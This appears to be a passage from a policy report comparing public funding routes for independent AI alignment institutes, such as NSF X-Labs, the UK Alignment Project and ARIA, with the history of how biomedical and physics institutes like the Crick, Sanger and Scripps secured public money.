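In 2023, NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that funded research on how to guarantee the safety of systems that contain machine-learning components. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and NSF announced $10.9 million in awards that year.

The partnership let private donors use NSF's scientific reviewers, and it treated AI safety as a subject for civilian science. But it would have done little to reduce an institute's dependence on one donor, because a grantee that already relied on Open Philanthropy would have received more of its money through a government agency.

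### CIFAR's grants in Canada

CIFAR granted $1 million to four projects, an average of $250,000 each. Because CIFAR made these grants under the Alignment Project, a Canadian non-profit could apply without the university post that NSERC requires. The non-profit might still have faced further conditions, since each coalition member could apply its own criteria and issue its own agreement.

LawZero is based in Montreal, but UK AISI did not say in its announcement which partner pays for LawZero's project, so the award does not show whether CIFAR itself funds independent institutes. A Canadian institute should ask CIFAR whether it does, and whether the funding will continue now that the UK has no second round planned for this year.

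### Public computers in the UK

Commercial providers supply the computing offered through the Alignment Project. The UK also owns powerful AI computers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which form a national service called the AI Research Resource. A grant from UK AISI does not necessarily include time on these machines. An institute has to apply for that separately, under the rules of whichever access scheme is open.

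The signatories of the open letter to UKRI complained that new bodies need a university partner to use public facilities. If that is true of the national AI computers, a new institute could receive public money to study large models but be unable to use the machines built for that work on its own. It would have to spend part of its budget on commercial cloud computing or bring a university into the project.

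### Open and restricted programmes compared

| | Alignment Project, first round | AI Forge, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Who can lead | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | US universities and military academies |
| Role for an independent institute | Lead or partner | Partner only, with approval |
| Award | Usually £50,000 to £1 million (about $67,000 to $1.3 million) | Up to $1.5 million, plus computing |
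| Length | Usually 6 to 24 months, with a default of one year | One year |
| Proposals per organisation | No limit | One |
| Ownership of results | The grantee, which licenses them to the fund | Shared under an open-source licence |
| Position in late 2026 | Closed, with no second round planned for 2026 | First round closed, more expected |

AI Forge offers more money per project, with a first-round cap about two and a half times the Alignment Project's average grant of roughly $600,000. The Alignment Project gives an institute more control, because the institute can propose its own topic, employ the lead researcher and hold the money.

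The two programmes differ much less in how long they fund projects. Most projects in either will last about a year, so neither would let an institute promise a researcher a three-year job. UK AISI recommended only four to six months for projects it funded directly, and other coalition members were more likely to fund longer ones.

An institute with 20 staff and running costs of £4 million a year would need nine average grants at once to fund itself entirely from grants like those in the Alignment Project's first round. At that round's success rate, it would have to submit about 120 proposals, and UK AISI would ask it to show that it could run nine projects at the same time. It would have to repeat this a year later, if there was another round. An institute could sensibly use such a grant to test an idea or build a record with a public funder, but it would still need core funding from someone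 else to pay its permanent staff.

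## Public funding designed for new independent institutes

A few public programmes aim to create research organisations rather than fund projects at existing ones. The largest is X-Labs, which NSF launched in May 2026 with a plan to spend $1.5 billion over ten years. It offers a new institute up to $50 million a year and requires the institute to run its own affairs. This is much closer to core funding than what the Alignment Project or AI Forge offers, but NSF chooses the subjects, and AI alignment is not yet one of them.

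### Focused research organisations

X-Labs grew out of an older idea, the focused research organisation. This is a temporary team that usually builds a tool, dataset or method that many other scientists need. Universities struggle with such work because PhD students leave after a few years and academic careers depend on papers. Companies avoid it when they can't sell the result. A focused research organisation hires engineers and permanent scientists, and closes or turns into something else when it has finished.

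Donors have paid for most of these teams so far. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* credits the teams with the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets, and with a 27-fold cut in the cost of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. A supporter of the model chose these examples, so they show that it can work but not how often it does.

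Some alignment research would suit the model, such as building software that lets outsiders inspect the internals of very large AI models. Conceptual research would not, because nobody can specify the finished product in advance. The Substack writer hhlee, who founded such an organisation, makes a similar distinction in *Building Science Under Real Constraints*. Small teams that can quickly abandon a bad direction are better for speculative ideas.

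### The Institute for Progress's proposal

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank on innovation policy, proposed a broader scheme. Its *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* asks the government to fund 25 independent research organisations at $10–50 million a year for seven years. There would be four kinds of award:

- X01, for institutes that do open-ended basic science
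- X02, for teams that remove one defined bottleneck, like focused research organisations
- X03, for organisations that pass money on to early ideas
- X04, for planning a new institute, worth $1–3 million over two years

At most 70% of the labs could renew for a second term, to leave room for newcomers.

In rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, think-tank co-founder Caleb Watney argues that existing federal grants for research centres require applicants to list their projects in advance, and often end up paying a loose group of professors to continue their own work. He would instead give each institute a block grant and judge it later on its whole record. Watney also suggests that an X02 award could go to an AI laboratory like the early OpenAI or DeepMind, if it were a nonprofit with a public-interest mandate. An alignment institute could easily fit that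 description.

### What NSF adopted

NSF asked for public comments on the programme, then called Tech Labs, in December 2025 and opened it five months later. The agency kept the think tank's name and the size of the awards but changed much of the rest.

| | Institute for Progress proposal | NSF programme |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 25 labs | No fixed number; $1.5 billion over ten years |
| Money for each lab | $10–50 million a year | $10–50 million a year, after a preparation phase |
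| Length | Seven years | Two to three years, then a similar period if NSF renews |
| Choice of subject | Left to the institute under X01 | NSF sets the topic; the team proposes a mission within it |
| Payment | Block grant | On completion of milestones |

NSF's version mostly resembles the X02 award, but starts with a planning grant. It has no equivalent of X01, the award that would have suited an alignment institute with a changing agenda. NSF's plan also averages only $150 million a year, enough for three labs at the highest rate or 15 at the lowest, whereas the proposal would cost between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year.

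Adam Russell, who runs the programme, told Ruiz (*A New Model for Science Funding*, 2026) that its attraction was the chance to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". NSF gives teams more freedom than an ordinary grant would, but it still funds them to build a specific technology.

### From application to full funding

NSF's solicitation is open to any "domestic responsible entity". It sets no minimum age, income or number of audited accounts, so a group could apply as soon as it had a legal identity and a federal registration. Unlike in AI Forge, nonprofits, companies and universities can all lead a team. The work must take place in the United States.

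The timetable for the programme's quantum topic, from NSF (2026), shows how quickly an applicant could move through the stages.

| Stage | What happens | Date for the quantum topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposal | The team submits up to eight pages | 24 July 2026 |
| Oral presentation | Invited teams present a budget and milestones | 31 August to 4 September 2026 |
| Phase 0 | The team prepares for about nine months with up to $1.5 million | From December 2026 |
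| Decision to proceed or stop | NSF reviews the team's plans and progress | From July 2027 |
| Phase 1 | The team works for two to three years on $10–50 million a year | From September 2027 |

A successful team would therefore have full funding about 14 months after applying, whereas a new British institute would need four years to win its first ordinary UKRI grant.

During Phase 0, the team writes plans for its governance, intellectual property, data and security. It also submits small, medium and large budgets for Phase 1 to show NSF what extra money would buy. Only Phase 0 teams can compete for Phase 1. A team must pass a second review to enter Phase 2, and NSF may add a third phase.

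Two staffing rules could affect alignment institutes in particular. Senior staff must normally work full-time for the lab by the start of Phase 1, so a professor could not lead it one day a week. They also cannot be citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reports that this includes dual citizens, though people from those countries may hold other roles. Many AI researchers are Chinese citizens, and an institute with a Chinese citizen among its scientific leaders would have to change its leadership or not apply.

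Applicants must also declare financial interests that could conflict with the work. For alignment researchers, that could include shares in AI companies.

### How NSF pays

NSF uses an Other Transaction agreement, a federal award whose terms NSF and the recipient negotiate case by case. It is neither a grant nor an ordinary procurement contract, and the federal rules for grants do not automatically apply. An institute could therefore try to build its full overheads into the price of each milestone instead of accepting the 15% de minimis rate.

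NSF pays a team only after accepting evidence that the team has met a milestone. Phase 1 has two kinds of milestones. Reporting milestones are quarterly reports and meetings. They bring in regular money, but NSF does not intend them to cover all of a large lab's running costs. Progress milestones are mainly technical, have measurable results, and should bring in substantially more.

This could leave a young institute short of cash. Suppose it spends $2 million a month and receives $2 million after each quarterly report. If its first progress milestone takes nine months, it will have spent $18 million by then and received only $4 million, so it needs $14 million from somewhere else. If it instead negotiates quarterly progress milestones that each pay $4 million, the gap never exceeds $6 million, provided it meets every milestone and NSF pays at once.

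Teams can renegotiate milestones as the technology changes, and NSF expects even good teams to miss some of the riskier ones. A team that misses a milestone can still reach Phase 2, but it doesn't receive the payment for that milestone.

### The test of autonomy

NSF's original solicitation set six conditions that a team must meet by Phase 1. The illustrative examples in the table's last column are not NSF's.

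| Condition | What NSF expects | Arrangement that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Leaders decide independently of any other organisation, in days rather than weeks | A university committee approves each partnership |
| Money | The lab allocates and spends its funds without a parent's approval | A host's finance office can block large purchases |
| Research direction | The lab can change its technical approach and choose its partners | A parent company approves research plans |
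| Intellectual property | The lab owns and licenses what it produces | A university owns its employees' inventions |
| Hiring | The lab hires, negotiates pay and signs contracts itself | Staff must fit a university's pay scale |
| Board | Any board is independent and not shared with a parent | The parent's directors also run the lab |

A nonprofit with its own board and no parent organization should meet all six conditions. University groups and subsidiaries of AI developers would have to change far more, which is the reverse of how public science funding usually works. The hiring condition would also let an alignment institute compete with AI companies on pay, although NSF would still see its budget.

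The test concerns independence from a parent organisation, not from NSF. The agency approves changes to senior staff, accepts or rejects milestones and decides whether the lab continues. A lab may change how it pursues its goal, but it would have to negotiate with NSF to change the goal itself. The six conditions also do not cover dependence on a single donor, so an institute with one large private funder could pass.

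The conditions are also open-ended. According to SamSearch (2026), a site that tracks federal contracts, NSF amended only this part of the solicitation on 23 June 2026. R&D World reports that the "test" became an "assessment" and that the list of factors is not exhaustive. An NSF adviser explained that a team could satisfy every listed factor and still have an independence problem that the list doesn't cover. At that point NSF had also not published the criteria for choosing Phase 1 teams. Founders should ask for the criteria in writing before they redesign an institute to suit the programme.

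### Starting inside a host and leaving it

A team does not need to be independent when it applies. NSF describes three possible arrangements:

- The team's own organisation holds the contract from the start, and pays some senior staff through subcontracts with their current employers until they can join full-time.
- A host, such as a university, holds the contract throughout but gives the lab enough autonomy to pass.
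- A host holds the contract during Phase 0 while the lab sets up its own governance, and the lab then leaves as a separate organisation.

In the third case, NSF can transfer the contract to the new organisation without another competition, as long as the mission, milestones and senior staff stay largely the same. This helps founders because an X-Labs team could take its contract along, whereas a researcher who leaves a university during an Alignment Project grant must apply again.

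An alignment group could use this route to start under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds money and employs staff for a project that has no legal status of its own. The group should agree with the sponsor from the start who will own the software and data it creates, because a sponsor that kept them would breach the condition on intellectual property. The group would also need the sponsor to put it forward, and each organisation can lead only two proposals per topic. The University of Colorado Boulder holds an internal competition for its places, according to its *NSF X-Labs Initiative*.

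### Could an alignment institute qualify?

NSF has announced five topics:

- scientific instruments for sensing and imaging
- quantum systems
- AI for physical systems, which NSF now calls "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems"
- the link between the sequence and function of proteins and genomes
- more energy-efficient computing

None of them covers the alignment of language models or other general-purpose AI. The nearest is AI for physical systems, with proposals due on 7 January 2027. It covers robots, human-robot interaction and training data that prepare machines for unpredictable conditions. An institute that works on mathematical guarantees could propose software that keeps a robot within safe limits even when it loses its connection to human operators. That would be a safety project, but most alignment institutes would have to abandon their current agenda to do it.

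NSF's general rules would still be an obstacle under a better topic. NSF wants platform technologies, meaning tools that others can use to build new research or industries, and expects results beyond papers and datasets. A widely usable tool for detecting deception in trained models might qualify, but a theory of why models might deceive their overseers would not qualify on its own. NSF also excludes incremental advances, proposals mainly for testbeds or data centres, and programmes with several lines of research but no single mission. The last exclusion could be a problem for the many alignment institutes that deliberately pursue several lines at once.

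NSF also excludes technologies that already attract substantial industry or venture capital investment. AI as a whole does, but the rule applies to the particular technology. An institute could argue that companies have little commercial reason to build safety tools that outsiders can use to check their models. Reviewers might answer that the leading AI companies already have large interpretability teams, so the institute would have a stronger case for methods those companies neglect.

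A typical alignment institute could not qualify under the topics announced so far. NSF asked for ideas for further topics in September 2026, with replies due by 30 October, and SamSearch lists the overall solicitation as open until May 2028. Russell, the programme's head, knows the field because he helped set up the government's centre for testing AI models. But NSF has not announced an alignment topic, so founders should not budget for one.

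### The first selections

On 7 December 2026 NSF announced that it intended to give Phase 0 awards to seven teams, all in scientific instruments. More than 300 teams had applied, according to the Chicago Quantum Exchange, which hosts one of the winners. At most about 2% of applicants were therefore selected.

The winners include several kinds of organisation. Theia Labs belongs to Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches focused research organisations. The Living Intelligence Observatory is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Qualla Labs is a company spun out of the University of Chicago and hosted by the Chicago Quantum Exchange. NSF has evidently kept its promise to consider different structures, but it has not yet decided whether any of these teams is independent enough for Phase 1.

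Competition will probably stay fierce after Phase 0, because funding all seven teams at the maximum rate would cost $350 million a year. That is more than twice the programme's average annual budget, which also has to cover labs in the other four topics.

### Will the money last?

NSF plans to spend the $1.5 billion over ten years, but its awards depend on the funds available each year. van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%*, reports that NSF's 2026 budget contained no money for X-Labs and that officials expanded the programme and sped up its launch while basic science programmes faced cuts. Some scientists quoted in Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* object to funding X-Labs at the expense of other research.

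The Federation of American Scientists rejects this account, arguing that the money comes from the budget of NSF's technology directorate, which Congress created to try new methods, and that X-Labs takes only about 2% of NSF's research spending. Even if that is right, the programme faces the same political risks as the rest of the agency. The president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF's research budget by more than half.

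In *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), the White House tells funding agencies to support "a new generation of mission-driven research organizations". An institute that wins an X-Lab award should still keep its private donors, because it could lose its main income at any of NSF's reviews.

### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

The UK came closer than the US to founding an alignment institute with public money. The government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research. It is separate from UKRI and does not use UKRI's eligibility list, so it can fund a new organisation directly.

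ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop AI systems whose safety people could check mathematically. In such a system, one component models the part of the world in which the AI will act, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof shows that the AI's actions will meet the specification. ARIA planned to give about £18 million to a single new non-profit that would develop the machine-learning part.

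ARIA's award would have solved several problems for a founder, because it was large enough to build an institute, it funded AI safety, and new organisations could compete for it without three years of accounts. The institute would still have had to work within ARIA's technical plan, so it would mainly have been free to choose how to carry out the research.

ARIA later dropped the award and concentrated on the programme's mathematical tools, so the non-profit never received the £18 million. Funders that can create an institute quickly can also reverse that decision quickly, so founders who prepare for such a competition should avoid hiring permanent staff or leaving secure jobs before they have a signed agreement. ARIA has since taken a smaller step towards new institutions, with a residency for people who want to found focused research organisations.

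### The Research Ventures Catalyst

The UK government's Research Ventures Catalyst supports new kinds of research organisation in any field, combining public money with money from donors or investors. In 2023, the government announced up to £50 million for this kind of co-investment. The Catalyst has backed organisations including Bind Research, a non-profit focused research organisation in London that studies proteins without a fixed shape.

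Co-investment would suit alignment institutes because many have a large donor but no public record. UKRI gives a new institute little credit for a donor's commitment, but under co-investment that commitment helps the institute get public funding, much as it would under the proposed list of trusted funders. Donors would also gain influence, since an institute without a private backer could not use the scheme.

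Because the Catalyst is a competition rather than a permanent fund, an alignment institute that opens in London in 2027 could use it only if the government runs another round. £50 million would also be a small amount to divide across all of science, and Resolution's private grant alone is more than twice that.

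## How independent biomedical institutes secured public money

Several independent biomedical institutes have had public support for decades, which no alignment institute has had yet. In the UK, the Medical Research Council (MRC), the part of UKRI that funds medical science, has a standing budget for institutes. In the US, a private donor usually paid to set up the institute, and its scientists then competed with university researchers for NIH project grants.

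UKRI classifies the institutes it supports by legal form, as independent bodies, parts of a university, or bodies that UKRI owns. The Medical Research Council (2023) reports that 20% of its annual spending goes to five institutes, which it reviews every five to seven years. Two of these, the Francis Crick Institute and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, have very different legal forms.

### The Francis Crick Institute

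The Francis Crick Institute, in London, is a registered charity and, unusually for a charity, a company limited by shares. Six founders own the shares, which they bought for £642 million: UKRI, Cancer Research UK, the medical foundation Wellcome, and three London universities. The institute's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025) states that the founders cannot receive dividends or transfer shares without the consent of all the others. UKRI asks new independent research organisations to prove who owns them, and shares make that easy.

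In April 2015 the Crick inherited a track record by taking over the staff and research of two older laboratories, one run by the MRC and the other by Cancer Research UK. Its main funders already knew the scientists, and the MRC could redirect money it was already spending on its laboratory.

In the year to March 2025, the Crick had an income of £246.2 million, of which 58% was core funding from its founders. Cancer Research UK gave £60.6 million of the core funding, UKRI £57.2 million and Wellcome £19.1 million. UKRI also awarded project grants, which brought its total to £81.4 million, a third of the Crick's income. Funding from other British government bodies and the EU brought the public share of income to about 36%.

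Each founder can nominate one trustee. The other six trustees, including the chair, are independent, so no founder can control the board alone, and the founders together have only half the votes. The board approves the scientific strategy and the budget, and the institute's 112 research groups work within them. The founders' main power comes at renewal, when they review the science and decide what to fund next.

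The Francis Crick Institute's current core award lasts seven years, to March 2029, but it grows by less than 2% a year and high inflation has eroded it. The institute stopped recruiting group leaders, bought much less equipment than planned and still ran a deficit of £8.6 million. If core funding rose by 1.8% a year and costs rose by 4%, for example, the award would buy 12% less in its seventh year than in its first. An alignment institute with a long award would face a worse problem if AI companies kept pushing up researchers' pay, so it should try to link the award's annual increase to its actual costs.

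The Crick holds £66.3 million in reserves, nearly twice its target, which gives it some protection against a bad year. More than half of the reserves are an endowment that began with £30 million from the MRC in 2019. The trustees must preserve that original sum until December 2029 unless something goes badly wrong.

### The Wellcome Sanger Institute

The Sanger Institute, near Cambridge, has grown to about 1,300 employees with very little government money. Wellcome and the MRC set it up in the early 1990s to sequence genomes, and Wellcome now owns it outright. According to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements*, Wellcome provided 74% of the institute's £180.3 million income in the year to September 2025. Government research grants came to £2.4 million, or just over 1%.

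Wellcome awarded the Sanger Institute £560 million for the five years to September 2026 and later raised the total to £619.5 million, partly to cover energy prices. When the board signed the accounts in December 2025, Wellcome had promised support until the end of 2026 but had not formally agreed any core funding beyond September. From October 2027, Wellcome and the institute plan to use a three-year budget that they review and extend each year. Although a five-year award gives more certainty at the start, it gives almost none near the end, whereas a rolling budget would always leave the institute with at least two years of planned funding, as long as each review extended it.

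The Wellcome Sanger Institute is a charity with its own board, so it passes the legal test of independence. But Wellcome owns the institute, reviews its science and approves its annual budget, and Wellcome's chief executive chairs the board. In 2024 the institute set up a committee of directors with no ties to Wellcome to handle conflicts between the institute and Wellcome, mainly over the management of their shared campus. The institute also aims to raise at least 20% of its grant income from sources other than Wellcome's core award, and according to its accounts it reached 19.6% in 2025.

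An alignment institute with one large donor could copy both measures cheaply. Neither would replace the donor's money if the donor left, but the committee would represent the institute's own interests in negotiations.

### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge is part of UKRI, so it isn't an independent institute in the legal sense. It began in 1947 as a small MRC unit in a university physics laboratory. Its scientists developed methods for sequencing DNA and for making monoclonal antibodies, the basis of many modern drugs. Work by its scientists has earned twelve Nobel Prizes, according to the LMB's *About Us* page.

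The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) gets its core funding from the Medical Research Council (MRC). In 2012 it was due to receive nearly £170 million over five years, or about £34 million a year, according to the laboratory's *LMB has been awarded £49m to study the human brain* (2012). The MRC's *MRC institutes, units and centres* describes the council's institutes as "very long-term flexible multidisciplinary investments".

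Scientists at a publicly owned laboratory can evidently still choose their own questions. John Walker, a Nobel laureate who worked at the LMB for many years, told Times Higher Education that nobody had instructed Fred Sanger to sequence DNA (*MRC unit closures a 'disaster' for curiosity-led research*, 2025). Walker may be partial as a loyal former member. The laboratory's freedom also depends on the MRC continuing not to interfere, because the LMB has no separate board that could refuse a change of policy or take the scientists elsewhere.

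| | Crick | Sanger | LMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity with six shareholders | Charity owned by Wellcome | Part of UKRI |
| Founding money | £642 million from the six founders | Wellcome and the MRC | The MRC |
| Route to public money | Took over an MRC institute | MRC support at the start; now competes for grants | Grew from an MRC unit |
| Public share of income | About 36% | Just over 1% | All of its core funding |
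| Length of support | Seven years | Five years, changing to a three-year rolling budget | Reviewed every five to seven years |
| Who reviews the work | The founders | Wellcome | The MRC |
| Who chooses the questions | The institute, under a board with six founder nominees | The institute, under a board chaired by Wellcome's chief executive | The laboratory's scientists, within the MRC's remit |

### Whitehead and Broad

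The Whitehead Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a nonprofit with its own board and budget. Edwin Whitehead, who made his fortune in medical instruments, founded it in 1982 and promised it about $135 million. He offered $35 million for the building, $5 million a year for running costs, and a $100 million endowment in his will.

Whitehead wanted the institute's scientists to be professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Some MIT professors objected that an outside board would then influence who joined their faculty. The two sides agreed that the institute would control its own finances and research, and that its leading scientists would hold MIT appointments and teach and supervise MIT students.

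The Whitehead Institute could apply for public money on its own because NIH accepts applications from nonprofits. Its affiliation with MIT helped its scientists win grants by attracting good researchers, supplying graduate students and giving the new institute a name that reviewers trusted. In return, the institute gave MIT a say in its senior appointments.

The Broad Institute, a genomics centre in the same city, became independent more gradually. The philanthropists Eli and Edythe Broad pledged $100 million in 2003, and MIT and Harvard launched the institute the next year, with MIT administering it. Many of its first staff came from a genome centre at the Whitehead that had been one of NIH's main partners in the Human Genome Project. The Broad therefore began with experienced teams and a long record of federal grants.

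Eli and Edythe Broad gave another $100 million in 2005 and a $400 million endowment in 2008. The Broad Institute became a separate nonprofit in 2009, after five years under a university's legal and financial systems. An alignment group could follow the same path, but the Broads' endowment gave the institute a strong position when it separated from its hosts. A group without such a donor might find that its university wanted to keep the grants, the equipment or the staff.

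NIH reviewers judge individual projects at both institutes rather than either institute as a whole. The scientists propose the questions, and private money lets them start work that has too little evidence to win a federal grant.

### Living on NIH project grants

Scripps Research, a nonprofit in San Diego that studies biology and chemistry, grew out of a clinic that the philanthropist Ellen Browning Scripps founded in 1924. It has long depended mainly on NIH project grants. NIH does not provide core funding to Scripps, so the institute's income depends on how many of its scientists win grants in each round.

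An institute with 100 five-year NIH grants would have to renew or replace 20 of them every year. At NIH's recent success rate of about 13%, that would take more than 150 applications a year, although renewals usually succeed more often than new proposals. The director also has little power to set a common agenda, because most of the money is for projects that individual scientists designed.

Scripps came close to losing its independence in 2014. Large contracts with drug companies had ended, federal money was tight, and the institute expected a deficit of about $21 million. Its leaders discussed a takeover by the University of Southern California, but its scientists protested, the talks collapsed and the president stepped down.

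A large public founding grant does not end an institute's dependence on competitive grants. In 2003 Florida pledged $310 million for Scripps to open a second campus there. The money paid for the early years, but the campus then had to rely on competitive grants, and in 2022 it became part of the University of Florida. The 15% cap on NIH overheads, which the courts blocked, would have put further pressure on such institutes.

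### What made access easier

Founding gifts paid for these institutes' staff and laboratories before the first public grants arrived, and later covered costs that project grants left out. An endowment can provide this support permanently. An institute that spends 4% of a $100 million endowment each year has $4 million a year to use. Resolution's $160 million grant is larger than the Whitehead's founding gift in cash terms, though not after inflation, and Resolution plans to spend the money rather than invest it. It could build an excellent record and still have no secure income when the grant ends.

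University affiliation mattered most in the US, where it brought students, staff and scientific credibility. Affiliation would help an alignment institute even more in Canada because of NSERC's rule on academic posts.

The MRC's standing budget made the biggest difference in the UK. Times Higher Education's *Scientists fear funding threat to 'stellar' MRC research units* (2023) reported that the MRC spent about 40% of its £548 million annual budget on institutes, units and centres. When the founders proposed the Crick, the MRC already had a way to support institutes long-term, staff who knew how to review them, and money in its budget. Founders of an alignment institute would first have to persuade a public funder to put all three in place.

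### The end of the MRC's research units

A place in a standing budget is not permanent. In July 2023 the MRC announced that it would replace its research units, most of which are inside universities, with a scheme called Centres of Research Excellence. Chemistry World reported in January 2025 that 19 units received about £100 million a year, an average of £5.3 million each.

| | Old unit | New centre |
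|---|---|---|
| MRC money | Up to about £10 million a year | Typically £3 million a year |
| Length | As long as the science needs it | Up to 14 years |
| Review | Every five years | In year six |
| Purpose | A research field or scientific need | One defined challenge |

The MRC designed its new centre funding scheme after a review in 2020. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, wrote in his *Letter from Lord Vallance to Lord Winston* that the review had found enormous strengths in the units and centres, but also opportunities for more agility and more collaboration with charities and industry. Patrick Chinnery, the MRC's executive chair, led the design of the scheme and also sits on the Crick's board. He wrote in *The MRC's new centre funding regime will maximise medical impact* (2024) that the MRC had to stop funding some things to make room for others.

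Chinnery argued that change was normal, since a unit had closed every 13 months over the previous 15 years. At that rate about 14 units closed, so the old system was less permanent than its defenders sometimes implied, and the MRC could already close weak units without abolishing the scheme.

More than 600 people, including the Nobel laureates Venki Ramakrishnan and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter of protest in January 2025. The University and College Union (2025), which organised the letter and represents some of the affected staff, said the MRC had consulted no stakeholders before the decision and had put thousands of skilled staff at risk of redundancy. It also argued that the MRC could have funded new challenges while keeping stable support for the units.

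Walker objected to the scheme's effect on research, saying it removed support for gifted experimentalists who did not want to lead a group. Some of them had worked with him for 20 or 30 years. The new centres can pay at most 30% of their lead scientists' salaries, according to Times Higher Education, so universities or other grants must cover the rest. The MRC replied that each team defines its own challenge and that the scheme supports basic science as well as treatments.

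That reply is only partly convincing. A team does write its own proposal, but Chinnery wants a challenge that somebody can explain in a sentence or two and that could see major progress within 14 years. That requirement favours scientists who can describe their goal in advance. The old units had more room to change direction after an unexpected result.

The Medical Research Council (MRC) made some concessions, adding money for PhD students after unit directors complained and offering universities extra help with senior salaries during the change. *MRC Centres of Research Excellence* argues that staff will be more secure because they will have open-ended university contracts instead of jobs that depend on a review every five years. That security depends on the university's finances, since the MRC pays the usual 80% of a centre's full cost.

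The protest did not stop the scheme. The first three units to apply to become centres were unsuccessful, and one of them, a public health unit in Glasgow with 80 jobs at risk, was due to close in 2025. The University of Glasgow told The Herald that it was trying to keep staff in other departments. By contrast, curiosity-driven work from the MRC's Brain Network Dynamics Unit was due to move into a new centre on brain disorders.

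By May 2026 the MRC had funded five centres, which would cost about £15 million a year at the typical rate. Vallance had told Parliament that the new centres would receive the same proportion of the MRC's money as the old units and centres. At two awards a year, the MRC would take 14 years to reach 28 centres, at £84 million a year. In the meantime some units are still running, and scientists from closed units have to look for project grants. The MRC had said that such grants could readily support these scientists, but Times Higher Education's *Three UK research councils suspend funding opportunities* (2026) reported in January that the MRC and two other councils had paused several of their main schemes. The MRC responded that it remained committed to funding curiosity-driven research through grants.

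The MRC's five institutes kept their separate status throughout. They were in a different budget category, and the review covered only units and centres. Legal independence does not explain the difference, because the LMB is as much a part of the public sector as any unit was. An alignment institute negotiating with a public funder should therefore ask which budget line will fund it and who can close that line.

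Private funders also withdraw core support, as Wellcome did from its university research centres. Many of the centres' grants ran out at the end of 2023. The Gurdon Institute in Cambridge lost about £2 million of a £15.6 million budget, according to Times Higher Education's *Top UK laboratories adjust as Wellcome Trust cuts core funding*. It had other income and survived the loss, but an institute with a single donor might not.

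### What alignment research shares with biomedicine

Alignment research shares some of the features that led governments and donors to build biomedical institutes. Parts of it need long-term teams and permanent technical staff, and it competes with industry for people. The Crick deals with this competition by setting pay at or above the middle of the range at universities, but at or below the middle of the range at comparable private employers. An alignment institute could use a similar rule to justify its salaries to a public funder, although AI companies pay so much that even salaries at the lower end of their range may look extravagant.

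The biggest difference is that no public funder has a standing budget for alignment institutes. The MRC's institutes receive a fifth of its budget, or about £110 million a year at its 2023 level. The Alignment Project's £27 million was for projects, not institutes.

Alignment also has no equivalent of a patient charity. A charity with many small donors can support an institute for decades, and no single donor can end that support. Alignment's few large donors don't provide that protection. Cancer Research UK, which raises much of its money from ordinary people who have seen cancer in their own families, funds the Crick and runs its fundraising. The charity's *2025/26 annual report and accounts supporting information* records £69.4 million in grants to the Crick, more than to any other institution. The March of Dimes, which raised money from the American public to fight polio, similarly helped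 Jonas Salk found the Salk Institute in 1960.

Expensive shared laboratories give biomedical institutes another advantage. A funder that has helped to build a £600 million laboratory has a strong reason to keep it open, and scientists from many fields can use the same microscopes. The nearest equivalent in alignment research is a computing cluster, but computers age quickly. The Wellcome Sanger Institute writes off computing equipment over three years and buildings over up to 50. A public funder could therefore buy an alignment institute a cluster without committing itself for much longer than a project grant lasts. Mathematical and conceptual research gives funders even less physical reason to support a permanent institute.

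Biomedical institutes are better organised politically, too. AIRI represents the independent ones in American debates over federal funding. In the UK, the National Research Organisations Group used *NRO to UKRI* (2026) to ask for sustainable funding on behalf of about 40 publicly funded science agencies and institutes. Alignment institutes could form a similar association, but almost none yet receive the regular public money that such groups defend.

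The Crick's history suggests that a government could start an institute without a new budget by moving an existing public alignment team into a charity and sharing the cost with several donors and universities. The charity would inherit experienced staff and a track record, and no founder would control its board. It would still need a core award that lasted longer than one government's spending plans.

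## How independent physics and mathematics institutes secured public money

A small alignment group resembles a theoretical physics institute more than a biomedical one, because both consist mostly of people and offices. A government that supports a theoretical physics institute must decide every few years whether its researchers are worth the money. Canada has repeatedly chosen to fund those at the Perimeter Institute. The much smaller London Institute for Mathematical Sciences gained access to British public grants but still depends mainly on private donors.

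### Eight years to eligibility in London

The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences is a charity with 16 staff that studies theoretical physics and mathematics. By its own account, it began in 2011 with a grant from DARPA, the US military research agency that now helps to run AI Forge. It became eligible for EU research money in 2015 and gained independent research organisation (IRO) status in 2019. Research Professional News reported that it was the first private research centre in the physical sciences with that status.

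The institute therefore received foreign public money first, which helped it win recognition at home. Its director, Thomas Fink, explains in *We need more research done outside universities* (Science in Parliament, 2021) that it gained IRO status partly because it had raised funding from agencies such as DARPA and the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. Many of those grants were joint awards with universities. A British alignment institute could build a similar funding record through Horizon Europe while it waits for its third set of audited accounts.

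Few other institutes have tried this. The London Institute calls itself Britain's only independent research institute in physics and mathematics. That is a slight exaggeration, because the Charity Commission's *London Mathematical Laboratory* page describes another small charity, with an income of £572,000, that runs a research institute for theoretical and applied science and mathematics.

### Project grants without core funding

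Fink examined the most recent £5.2 billion awarded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the part of UKRI that funds most British research in mathematics and the physical sciences. Universities and their joint ventures received 97.4%, and another 2.4% went to a battery research institution and the national fusion centre. Independent research organisations received less than 0.2%, or at most about £10 million.

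These figures show how little money reached such bodies, but not whether the council treated them unfairly. Only a handful of IROs worked in the physical sciences, so they probably submitted few applications. Fink also had an obvious stake in the argument.

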